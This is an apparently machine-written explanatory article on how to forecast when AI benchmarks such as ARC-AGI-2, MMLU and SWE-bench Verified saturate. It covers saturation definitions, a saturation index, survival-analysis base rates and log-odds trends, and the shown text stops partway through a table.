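# Forecasting when AI benchmark scores will saturate

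## What does it mean for a benchmark to saturate?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or visual puzzles, and the score is usually the percentage a system gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and these scores inform decisions about deployment and regulation. A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that nobody can reliably tell them apart by their scores. Forecasting saturation means estimating when this will happen, and so how long the benchmark will remain useful.

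The frontier score is the best score anyone has published for any system by a given date, so it cannot fall over time. The ceiling is the highest score a correct system could reach. It can be below 100% because mislabelled test examples may put a perfect score out of reach even for the best hypothetical model, as Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. A threshold is a score, such as 90%, that someone picks as a milestone.

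The frontier score depends on which systems count. ARC-AGI-1, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. A system sees a few examples of a transformation and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best score in that year's prize contest, which used a separate hidden test set, was 53.5%, and that nobody claimed the grand prize for reaching 85%. Whether any system had passed 85% therefore depended on whether o3 counted or only contest entries did.

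### Four events that share a name

People call a benchmark saturated when a system passes a human baseline, when the frontier score passes a round number such as 90%, when the top models become statistically indistinguishable, or when the maintainer declares the benchmark finished. ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles released in March 2025 as a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, shows how much these criteria can differ. Its maintainer, the ARC Prize Foundation, scores commercial models on 120 unpublished tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

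The date when a system first passed a human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 depends on which humans one counts. The ARC Prize Foundation lists a human score of 100% for a panel, meaning that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it, in whole or in part. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* uses the foundation's charts to estimate that the average participant solved at most 53% of the 120 tasks, and also cites a figure of 60% for average human performance from elsewhere on the foundation's website. On 5 December 2025, ARC Prize reported a verified score of 54% for a system that Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was above the 53% estimate but below the 60% figure and the panel's 100%.

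By about March 2026, two leading models were nearly level. IntuitionLabs, a secondary source, lists Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3%. With 120 tasks, that 1.3-point gap amounts to fewer than two tasks, and each score has a sampling error of more than three points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trailed at 69% to 75%, so only the top two were this close.

In the same month, on 25 March 2026, the benchmark's maintainer, the ARC Prize foundation, launched a successor built from interactive games (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The Decoder described both earlier versions as effectively saturated. Besides the high scores, the foundation wanted a new design because it believed that frontier models had trained, by accident or on purpose, on very large numbers of similar puzzles. It cited as evidence a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number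 code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The foundation still kept ARC-AGI-2 in its 2026 contest for open-source solutions, where the previous year's winner had scored 24%.

A verified score above 90% came later. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 90.4% for that Anthropic model on 24 July 2026. IntuitionLabs also lists 97.9% for a Confluence Lab system and 95.1% for an Imbue system, so a forecaster who accepts those figures would probably give an earlier date for passing 90%.

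| Event on ARC-AGI-2 | Date |
|---|---|
| Verified score above the average human tester (about 53%) | 5 December 2025 |
| Two leading models within sampling error of each other | about March 2026 |
| Successor launched; press calls ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated | 25 March 2026 |
| Verified score above 90% | by 24 July 2026 |
| Verified score equal to the human panel (100%) | not reached by Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 |

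Whether developers still use a benchmark is a separate question from whether it has saturated. The reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no scores for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that a developer may drop a benchmark because of cost or marketing strategy, so a missing score is weak evidence of saturation.

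### The statistical definition

Indistinguishability needs a more exact definition than the other events because it depends on how much noise one allows for. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) defines saturation as the "loss of reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". This requires that the top models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and that they be approaching the ceiling suggested by results so far. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the paper calls it stagnation. The definition deliberately leaves out human performance because human baselines are patchy and models may still differ measurably after passing them.

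Stagnation can end suddenly. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's language models rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, before o3 reached 75.7% that December. In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) use this benchmark as their example of stagnation that a breakthrough resolved. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported that Chollet considered the benchmark close to saturation at the time of the o3 result. A flat curve is therefore poor evidence that scores have reached a ceiling. Ott and colleagues note that scores can also plateau because the technology has stopped improving or because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark.

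Akhtar and colleagues built a saturation index to measure how tightly the top scores cluster, and applied it to 60 language-model benchmarks. For a benchmark with n tasks, they calculate the index as follows.

1. Take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, as fractions between 0 and 1.
2. Replace the number of tasks with a smaller effective size, m = n^0.5, the square root of n.
3. Estimate the standard error of the gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce: SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m].
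4. Divide the gap by that error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
5. Compute the index: exp(−R²).

If the five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. The paper calls saturation very high from 0.9 upwards, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below 0.01.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. The effective size is √500, or about 22.4, which gives a standard error of 0.071. R is then 0.02/0.071, or 0.28, and the index is about 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. If the formula used all 500 tasks instead, the standard error would be 0.015, R would be 1.33 and the index would be about 0.17. The same scores would then count as low saturation, three categories lower.

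Real data behave the same way. For MATH-500, the reported best score is 99.2%, the fifth-best is 98.2%, and the index is 0.92. With the full test size, the index would be about 0.14.

They shrink n because benchmarks in their sample range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand, and using the raw size would give the largest ones standard errors so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated. This is a sensible way to put very different benchmarks on one scale, but it doesn't estimate the noise in any particular test. The textbook standard error for 500 independent tasks uses n = 500.

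The authors recalculated the index with other settings to check how much their choices matter. In the table below, α is the exponent that turns n into the effective size, so 0.5 gives the square root, 1 gives the full test size and 0 ignores test size. The rank correlation measures how similarly two versions of the index rank the benchmarks, and 1 means the order is identical.

| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that stay in the same category |
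|---|---|---|
| Top 3 models against top 5 | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0.5 against α = 0 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 0.5 against α = 1 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues stress the high correlations and add that most benchmarks that change category move only to a neighbouring one. That is reassuring for ranking benchmarks by saturation. It is less reassuring for forecasting whether a particular benchmark will cross 0.7, because fewer than one benchmark in five keeps its category when the full test size replaces the square root. A forecasting question about that threshold therefore has to include the settings. The defaults may be becoming a convention, since *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reuses both the five models and the square root.

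The category names also fit poorly with ordinary significance testing. By the paper's own criterion, two scores are statistically alike at the 95% level when R is at most 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or more. Most of the "low saturation" range therefore consists of benchmarks whose first and fifth models have statistically alike scores. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is one of them. Its top five models span 11.4 points, which gives an R of 1.23 and an index of 0.22.

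The formula also has no separate term for the ceiling, because the authors use the best observed score as a stand-in for it. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of language models, gets an index of 0.99 although its leaders score only about 79%, which the authors suggest is stagnation. A high index shows that the leaders' scores are close together, but determining whether they are at the ceiling requires evidence about the tasks.

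A benchmark can also be saturated for the strongest models but still useful for weaker ones. *SimGuide* (2026) compares ways of giving an AI agent information about its user's preferences. When the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model in the study, the paper's benchmark separated all five pairs of methods compared. It separated three pairs with GPT-4o and only two with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

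### Three forms of forecast

A forecaster can predict the score on a given date, the date of a given score, or whether a score will reach a given level by a given date (a threshold question). "What will the frontier score be on 31 December?" calls for a range of scores with probabilities. "When will a system first reach 90%?" calls for a range of dates, with some probability that it never happens. "Will a system reach 90% by 31 December?" calls for a single probability.

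Because the frontier score cannot fall, it is at least 90% on 31 December if and only if it first reached 90% on or before that day. A complete forecast of the score on 31 December therefore gives the probability of reaching any level by that day, and a complete forecast of the date the score first reaches 90% gives the probability of reaching 90% by any deadline.

A threshold answer can't be turned back into a full forecast, because it leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who expects a year-end score of 88%, with bell-shaped uncertainty and a standard deviation of 3 points, gives about a 25% chance of reaching 90%. So does one who expects 85% with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. But they disagree about nearly every other question about the score. For example, the first gives a score below 80% a chance of under 1%, while the second gives it about 25%.

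The link between dates and deadlines also fails for indistinguishability, because models that are tied can later separate. In the example with 500 tasks, suppose a new model scores 98% while the fifth-best score stays at 93%. The index, with its default settings, falls from 0.92 to 0.52. Anyone writing a question about that kind of saturation must specify whether the index has to be high on the closing date or at some point before it.

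The four events need separate forecasts because they depend on different things. When the top score reaches 90% depends on how fast the best system improves and on whether the ceiling allows 90% at all. A tie depends on the fifth-best developer as much as on the best, and on the number of tasks. A maintainer's announcement depends on the maintainer's decision, and often on whether a successor is ready. The human baseline depends on who took the test and how the maintainer summarised their results. Occasionally a benchmark's design makes two events coincide. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that needs no more actions than the reference human players scores 100%, so it reaches the top of the scale by matching the human baseline.

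Even a forecast about one event is ambiguous until someone writes down its resolution, the rules for deciding the outcome. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2, which the LessWrong poster had not thought possible. The post still predicted that no score would ever pass 95%. That prediction has failed if Confluence Lab's 97.9% counts. If only scores verified by ARC Prize count, it still holds, with Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%.

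## How long have past benchmarks lasted?

A forecaster with no specific information about a benchmark can start from a base rate, such as how long comparable benchmarks took to reach the same score. Among 13 well-known benchmarks launched between 2019 and 2025, the median time from launch to a frontier score of 90% was about 25 months. The fastest took 14 months and the slowest up to 80. The median is fragile, because adding one benchmark can raise it to 46 months. Two earlier surveys cover many more benchmarks, but neither measures lifetimes directly.

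### The record up to 2022

Ott and colleagues compiled the largest history, covering 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. They took the results from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark scores from research papers. Most of the benchmarks attracted little attention, and only 51% had results from three or more dates.

To compare how scores rose over time, the researchers kept only series with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the total. Some benchmarks have several series because they report more than one measure. The researchers rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and used a clustering algorithm to group the curves by shape.

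| Pattern | Series | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

The 35% includes both benchmarks that hit their ceiling and benchmarks on which progress stopped for other reasons, so it isn't a saturation rate. The two are mixed because the rescaling puts the top of each curve at the best score anyone had achieved, whether that was 99% or 60%. The 22% of series that looked stuck and then jumped matter as much to a forecaster.

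Ott and colleagues also tracked when benchmarks were abandoned, counting a benchmark as disbanded from the year in which results stopped appearing for good. Very few were disbanded before 2020, and the number peaked in 2021. The researchers caution that the peak is partly an artefact of their data ending in mid-2022. A benchmark with no results in the final months may still have received new ones later.

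The data are also missing many record scores, which makes crossings look later than they were. The team sampled 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets and found 14 that reported a record score. Scaling up from this sample gives an estimate of about 291 such papers, of which the website had 95, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

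### Sixty benchmarks at one moment

A newer count by Akhtar and colleagues covers only text benchmarks for language models. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, which brought the total to 60. Their saturation index measures how tightly the top five scores on a benchmark cluster. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7 on the index, including 14 that scored at least 0.9.

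Their abstract links saturation to age. Of the benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% counted as saturated, against 54.5% of those older than 60 months. With 60 benchmarks split into three age groups of about 20, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 16 points, which is larger than the 11.6-point gap they found. They acknowledge that the trend isn't statistically significant.

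Age is a stronger predictor in the regression, which predicts the index from many properties at once. Age and the number of test items are its most consistent predictors. The result for test items is partly circular, because the index's formula gives a larger benchmark a lower value for the same gap. The age result doesn't have this problem, but the regression fits many properties to only 60 cases, so overfitting may partly explain why it accounts for 88% of the variation.

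The study also concludes that hiding the test questions doesn't prevent saturation, and advises benchmark creators not to rely on it. But it compares 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. If two of the four private benchmarks are saturated, the standard error is 25 percentage points, so the true rate for private benchmarks could be almost anything. The comparison is therefore too small to show whether private test sets help.

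A snapshot also goes out of date quickly. Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI as an example of an expert-made benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. By July 2026 ARC Prize had recorded 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-1. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, illustrates the opposite error. The study lists a best score of 87.7% and a fifth-best of 82.9%, which gives an index of about 0.80 and so counts as high saturation. But the frontier score reached 93% by the end of 2025. (The study also lists 564 questions for this benchmark, whereas *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) puts the full set at 198. With 198, the index would be 0.88.)

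The study probably also excluded some saturated benchmarks, because it left out those without recent scores, and people stop updating a benchmark's leaderboard when the benchmark stops being informative. The share of old benchmarks that have saturated may therefore be higher than 54.5%.

### Crossing dates for thirteen benchmarks

The table below gives the first month in which a published score reached each level, though models may have reached it earlier. A dash means no listed score had reached that level by the date in the last column.

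Most of the figures come from Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists dated scores for MMLU and SWE-bench Verified. The MATH scores and GPQA Diamond's launch score come from Akhtar and colleagues, and most of the ARC-AGI scores come from ARC Prize. The final FrontierMath Tier 4 score, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

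| Benchmark | Launch | First score | 50% by | 80% by | 90% by | 95% by | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | Nov 2019 | 0% | Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 | Jul 2026 | Jul 2026 | 97.5%, Jul 2026 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | Sep 2020 | 43.9% | Mar 2023* | Mar 2023* | Dec 2024* | – | 91.8%, Dec 2024 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Mar 2021 | 6.9% | Jan 2025† | Jan 2025† | Jan 2025† | Jan 2025† | 99.2%, 2025 |
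| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Jul 2023 | about 15% | Feb 2026 | – | – | – | 74.3%, Feb 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Nov 2023 | 38.8% | Dec 2024* | Dec 2024* | Dec 2025 | – | 93%, Dec 2025 |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | Nov 2023 | not listed | Mar 2025 | Mar 2025 | – | – | 88.2%, Feb 2026 |
| OSWorld (desktop computer tasks) | Apr 2024 | about 12% | Sep 2025* | – | – | – | 66.3%, Dec 2025 |
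| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | Jun 2024 | 56–73% | Jun 2024 | Dec 2024 | Nov 2025 | – | 91.2%, Feb 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Aug 2024 | 49.0% | Mar 2025* | Apr 2026* | Jul 2026 | Jul 2026 | 97.0%, Jul 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Aug 2024 | 15% | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | – | 93%, Feb 2026 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | Oct 2024 | about 17% | Feb 2026 | – | – | – | 64.4%, Feb 2026 |
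| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | Mar 2025 | not listed | Dec 2025 | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | – | 90.4%, Jul 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | Jul 2025 | about 5% | Sep 2026† | Sep 2026† | Sep 2026† | Sep 2026† | 97.6%, Sep 2026 |

\* The developer's own score. † The task set changed after launch.

Where a source gives only a model's name, the date is the month of that model's release, and "early 2026" counts as February. MMLU-Pro's first score is estimated from GPT-4o's 88.7% on MMLU and the typical drop from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, which Stanford HAI puts at 16 to 33 points. The later MATH scores come from a subset of 500 problems. The research group Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath Tier 4's original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, so the benchmark's first and last scores are not strictly comparable. For ARC-AGI-2, only scores that ARC Prize verified count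 towards 90%.

Some dates are imprecise because few scores are on record. All of Kaliaperumal's MMLU scores are for OpenAI models, so another company's model may have passed 90% before December 2024. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks but found scores for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. On the five benchmarks he examined most closely, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, each frontier curve has only 7 to 10 points. With so few points, the frontier can appear to jump from below 80% to above 90% even though other models scored in between.

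SuperGLUE (language understanding), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs) would also belong in the table, but these surveys don't give a reliable month for when scores on them passed 90%. Kaliaperumal says only that SuperGLUE, its predecessor GLUE and the reading test SQuAD saturated within roughly two years of launch.

### From launch to 90%

Nine of the 13 benchmarks reached 90%, after 14, 16, 17, 18, 23, 25, 46, 51 and 80 months, a median of 23 months. The other four were still below 90% when their records ended: MLE-bench after 16 months, OSWorld after 20, MMMU after 27 and WebArena after 31. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the time to reach 90% is unknown but longer than the time observed.

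Dropping the censored benchmarks makes saturation look faster than it is. Counting them as never saturating makes it look too slow, because MLE-bench had only 16 months to saturate. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, counts each benchmark for only as long as it was observed. The calculation has four steps.

1. Sort the benchmarks by how many months each one lasted, whether it ended in a crossing or in the end of its record.
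2. At each month with a crossing, count the benchmarks that were still below 90% and still under observation just before it. A record that ends in the same month still counts.
3. Calculate the share of those benchmarks that did not cross in that month.
4. Multiply these shares together, month after month. The running product estimates the share of benchmarks still below 90%.

At month 14, one of 13 benchmarks crosses, so the estimated share that has not yet crossed is 12/13, or 92%. At month 16, one of the remaining 12 crosses, and the estimate falls to 12/13 × 11/12, or 85%. The record for MLE-bench also ends that month, so only 10 benchmarks remain under observation at month 17. When one of them crosses, the estimate falls by a tenth to 76%.

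| Months since launch | Benchmark that crossed | Under observation | Estimated share still below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13 | 92% |
| 16 | ARC-AGI-2 | 12 | 85% |
| 17 | MMLU-Pro | 10 | 76% |
| 18 | Cybench | 9 | 68% |
| 23 | SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 58% |
| 25 | GPQA Diamond | 6 | 48% |
| 46 | MATH | 3 | 32% |
| 51 | MMLU | 2 | 16% |
| 80 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 0% |

The median is 25 months, the point at which the estimate first falls below half. The estimated chance of reaching 90% within two years is 42%. Dropping the censored cases would have given 56% (five of nine), and counting them as failures to reach 90% would have given 38% (five of 13).

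Because there are so few benchmarks, the usual formula gives the 42% a standard error of about 15 points, for a 95% range of roughly 14% to 70%. The median is even less stable, so it's safer to use the whole curve. For example, adding τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents on which Stanford HAI lists a best score of 70.2% about 20 months after launch, would raise the share still below 90% after month 25 from 48% to 50.1%. The median would then jump from 25 months to 46, when the next benchmark reached 90%.

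The method assumes that benchmarks whose records end early would have continued much like the rest. That is reasonable for WebArena or OSWorld, whose records end because a survey stopped collecting data, but it is a poor assumption for MMLU at the 95% level. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* documents that developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores for their strongest models. The record therefore ends just when reaching 95% has become more likely, and a model might be able to score 95% without anyone publishing the result. A forecaster who treats MMLU as an ordinary censored case would overestimate how long benchmarks take to reach 95%.

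### From 80% to 90%

Many forecasts concern a benchmark on which scores are already near the maximum. Seven benchmarks in the table have a recorded date for reaching 80% and enough later data to track scores towards 90%.

| Benchmark | First recorded score above 80% | Months until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85.1% | 3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | 5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.3% | 11 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 12 |
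| ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | at most 19 |
| MMLU | 86.4% | at most 21 |
| MMMU | 81.3% | more than 11 |

Two of the seven benchmarks (29%) reached 90% within six months. MMMU's record stops at 88.2% after 11 months, so it is a censored case when estimating the share that reached 90% within a year. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of that share is 62%.

These estimates could easily shift. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond each took about 12 months to go from 80% to 90%, and if both had taken two months longer, the 12-month estimate would fall from 62% to about 29%. The estimates could also be too low, because ARC-AGI-1 and MMLU may have reached 90% well before the recorded month. Three more benchmarks passed both levels but have no separate date for each. One of them, FrontierMath Tier 4, must have gone from 80% to 90% within nine months, because its best score at the end of 2025 was only 31.3%. Overall, a benchmark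 at 80% has had perhaps a 20% to 50% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and better than even odds within a year.

The starting scores also matter. On most of these benchmarks, a single new model raised the top score from the seventies or below to 85% or more, so the first recorded score above 80% left less than six points to go. A benchmark at exactly 80% has further to climb than most of this sample did. But a small remaining gap doesn't guarantee a quick finish, as MMLU-Pro scores took 11 months to rise from 89.3% to 90.1%.

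### What famous benchmarks leave out

All 13 benchmarks are well known, and a benchmark's popularity is related to how quickly it saturates, because developers work on the scores they expect to publish, and they publish scores on benchmarks that other people follow. Ott and colleagues found the same concentration on popular benchmarks in the older data. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined. In a sample of 40 datasets, 35% of the popular ones had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. Benchmarks that few people follow rarely get a dated series of scores, so few of them could be included in a table like the one above.

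Results on less well-known benchmarks in the *AI Index* suggest how much this matters. On MortgageTax, which tests whether models can extract figures from tax documents, the top 15 models all scored between 65.9% and 69.4% in early 2026. On MVBench, a test of video understanding, the best score was 74.1%. On RLBench, which tests simulated robot arms, the success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026. In the 2025 contest on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household chores, the best robot system fully completed 12.4% of the tasks.

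Suppose the sample left out six obscure benchmarks that were each still below 90% after 30 months. Including them would lower the estimated chance of reaching 90% within two years from 42% to 28%. The 42% is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a benchmark that leading developers report at every release, but a forecaster should start lower for a specialised benchmark that few developers run.

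The sample is also biased somewhat the other way, towards slow saturation. It includes ARC-AGI-1, which is famous partly because it resisted language models for five years, and a random sample would contain few cases like it. It also leaves out SuperGLUE, GSM8K and HumanEval, which have all saturated. Neither effect seems large enough to offset the absence of thousands of benchmarks that hardly anyone tried to beat.

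### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

Stanford HAI writes that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. Kaliaperumal also argues that turnover has accelerated, citing lifetimes of about two years for GLUE, four for MMLU and two for SWE-bench Verified. In order of launch, those lifetimes rise and then fall rather than shrinking steadily. The language tests of 2018 and 2019 lasted only about two years, which is also the median for recent benchmarks.

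The table shows shorter lifetimes for newer benchmarks, but this could reflect a single wave of progress on old and new benchmarks together. The three benchmarks from before 2022 took 46, 51 and 80 months to reach 90%, while the ten launched from July 2023 onwards have a Kaplan-Meier median of 23 months. However, all nine recorded crossings fall between December 2024 and September 2026. When models pass many benchmarks in the same short period, the ones that launched last will almost automatically have the shortest lifetimes.

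Comparing lifetimes also ignores how hard each benchmark was at launch. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on a common scale. It assigns each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope determines how quickly scores rise once models become good enough. The best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on that scale. A benchmark's lifetime then depends on how far its difficulty exceeds the capability of current models, on its slope, and on the pace of progress. Lifetimes can therefore shorten even if progress doesn't speed up, if creators release benchmarks that are easier or have steeper slopes.

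Benchmarks vary a great deal in difficulty. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* fits a similar model to individual questions and finds that benchmarks in the same field cover distinct ranges of difficulty. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) notes that scores often drop when a harder benchmark replaces an older one in the same field. It calls a benchmark saturated once any model reaches 80%, and compares the release years of saturated and unsaturated benchmarks. This comparison can't show whether an unsaturated benchmark is hard or just new, because models have had less time to reach 80% on recent benchmarks.

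Odds, the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed, allow a fairer comparison of pace. A score of 80% means odds of 4, and a score of 90% means odds of 9. Kaliaperumal fitted a trend to SWE-bench Verified and found that the odds grew about 5.8-fold a year. At that pace, a benchmark that starts at 49% reaches 90% in about 15 months, while one that starts at 5% takes about 35 months, so starting difficulty alone can more than double a benchmark's lifetime.

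The next table applies the same measure to the nine benchmarks with a usable starting score. This measure compares only the first and last scores, so it is cruder than a fitted trend.

| Benchmark | Launch | Change in score | Months between | Yearly growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% to 91.8% | 51 | 1.9-fold |
| MATH | 2021 | 6.9% to 98.3% | 46 | 5.7-fold |
| WebArena | 2023 | 15% to 74.3% | 31 | 3-fold |
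| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 38.8% to 93% | 25 | 4.3-fold |
| OSWorld | 2024 | 12% to 66.3% | 20 | 5-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | 49% to 97% | 21 | 7.5-fold |
| Cybench | 2024 | 15% to 93% | 18 | 18-fold |
| MLE-bench | 2024 | 17% to 64.4% | 16 | 5.1-fold |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2025 | 5% to 97.6% | 14 | about 300-fold |

Progress on most of the recent benchmarks was no faster than on MATH, which dates from 2021. The recent benchmarks' median is 5.1-fold a year, compared with 5.7-fold for MATH. MATH's figure is somewhat inflated because its starting score comes from GPT-2, which was already old in 2021. Progress on MMLU was much slower than on any of the others, so whether progress looks faster now depends heavily on whether the recent benchmarks are compared with MATH or MMLU.

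Cybench and FrontierMath Tier 4 are the best evidence for a real speed-up. Both have few problems, though, so a single answer can change the odds a lot when the score is near 100%. FrontierMath's score of 97.6% on 43 problems leaves about one unsolved. If the model had missed one more, the benchmark's growth would have been about 165-fold instead of 300-fold. That would still be far faster than for any other benchmark in the table, although the corrected problem set may account for part of the rise.

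The ten benchmarks launched since July 2023 are the closest comparison for one launching now, and their median of 23 months is a reasonable starting estimate. The launch score should then raise or lower that estimate. A benchmark will probably last less than two years if the best models already score 50% at launch, and longer if they score 5%, although FrontierMath Tier 4 started at about 5% and lasted 14 months.

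## Do scores slow down near the ceiling?

Scores usually gain fewer percentage points a month as they approach the ceiling. Arithmetic alone can produce that slowdown when models are improving steadily, so forecasters need a scale that removes this effect to tell whether progress itself has slowed. On such a scale, progress slowed over the final stretch on ARC-AGI-2 and MMLU, sped up on FrontierMath Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified, and barely changed pace on GPQA Diamond.

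### The logistic curve and log-odds

Suppose the odds of solving a task double every few months. A score of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and doubling them raises the score to about 2%. The same doubling raises a score of 50% to 67%, but a score of 95% only to 97.4%. The score therefore rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again, following a logistic curve.

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the repeated doubling into repeated addition. For a score p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. On this scale, a logistic curve becomes a straight line that rises by k per month.

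1. Write the log-odds as ln p − ln(1 − p).
2. Differentiate with respect to time and set the result equal to k: (1/p + 1/(1 − p)) × dp/dt = k.
3. The bracket equals 1/(p(1 − p)), so dp/dt = k × p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0475 at 95%. Scores therefore rise about a fifth as fast at 95% as at 50%, even when the underlying pace is the same.

The table below uses the pace that Kaliaperumal estimated for SWE-bench Verified, a 5.8-fold yearly growth in odds, which equals 0.146 log-odds a month.

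| Starting score | Points a month at that score | Next stretch | Distance in log-odds | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 50% to 80% | 1.39 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 80% to 90% | 0.81 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 90% to 95% | 0.75 | 5.1 |
| 95% | 0.7 | 95% to 99% | 1.65 | 11.3 |

Going from 90% to 95% takes almost as long as going from 80% to 90%, because both halve the number of failures. Going from 95% to 99% takes twice as long, because it cuts failures to a fifth.

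If faulty tasks hold the ceiling C below 100%, the formula becomes ln(p/(C − p)), which increases the distance between scores near the ceiling. With a ceiling of 94%, the distance from 80% to 90% is 1.37 instead of 0.81.

There is some reason to expect this shape. Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* applies a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing, to the results of 134 systems on the benchmark's 500 tasks. The model gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty z, and the log-odds that a system solves a task are θ − z. After being fitted to 80% of the results, the model was tested on the remaining 20%, where it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time.

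If all tasks were equally difficult and the best system's ability rose at a constant rate, the frontier score would follow a logistic curve exactly. Neither condition holds strictly. The Rasch results don't show how ability changes over time, so that has to be estimated from dated scores.

### Five benchmarks on the final stretch

The next table divides each score path into stretches. The last column is the average change in log-odds per month, with 100% as the ceiling throughout.

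SWE-bench Verified appears as two series. One takes the best score anyone reported, which mixes different harnesses (the software around a model during a test). The other comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an independent leaderboard, and uses only models that ran in the same minimal harness. Its dates are the models' release months.

| Benchmark | Stretch | Score | Points a month | Log-odds a month |
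|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 to Feb 2026 | 3.0% to 84.6% | 9.1 | 0.58 |
| | Feb to Jul 2026 | 84.6% to 92.5% | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| | Jul to Sep 2026 | 92.5% to 95.0% | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul to Dec 2025 | about 5% to 31.3% | 5.3 | 0.43 |
| | Dec 2025 to May 2026 | 31.3% to 48% | 3.3 | 0.14 |
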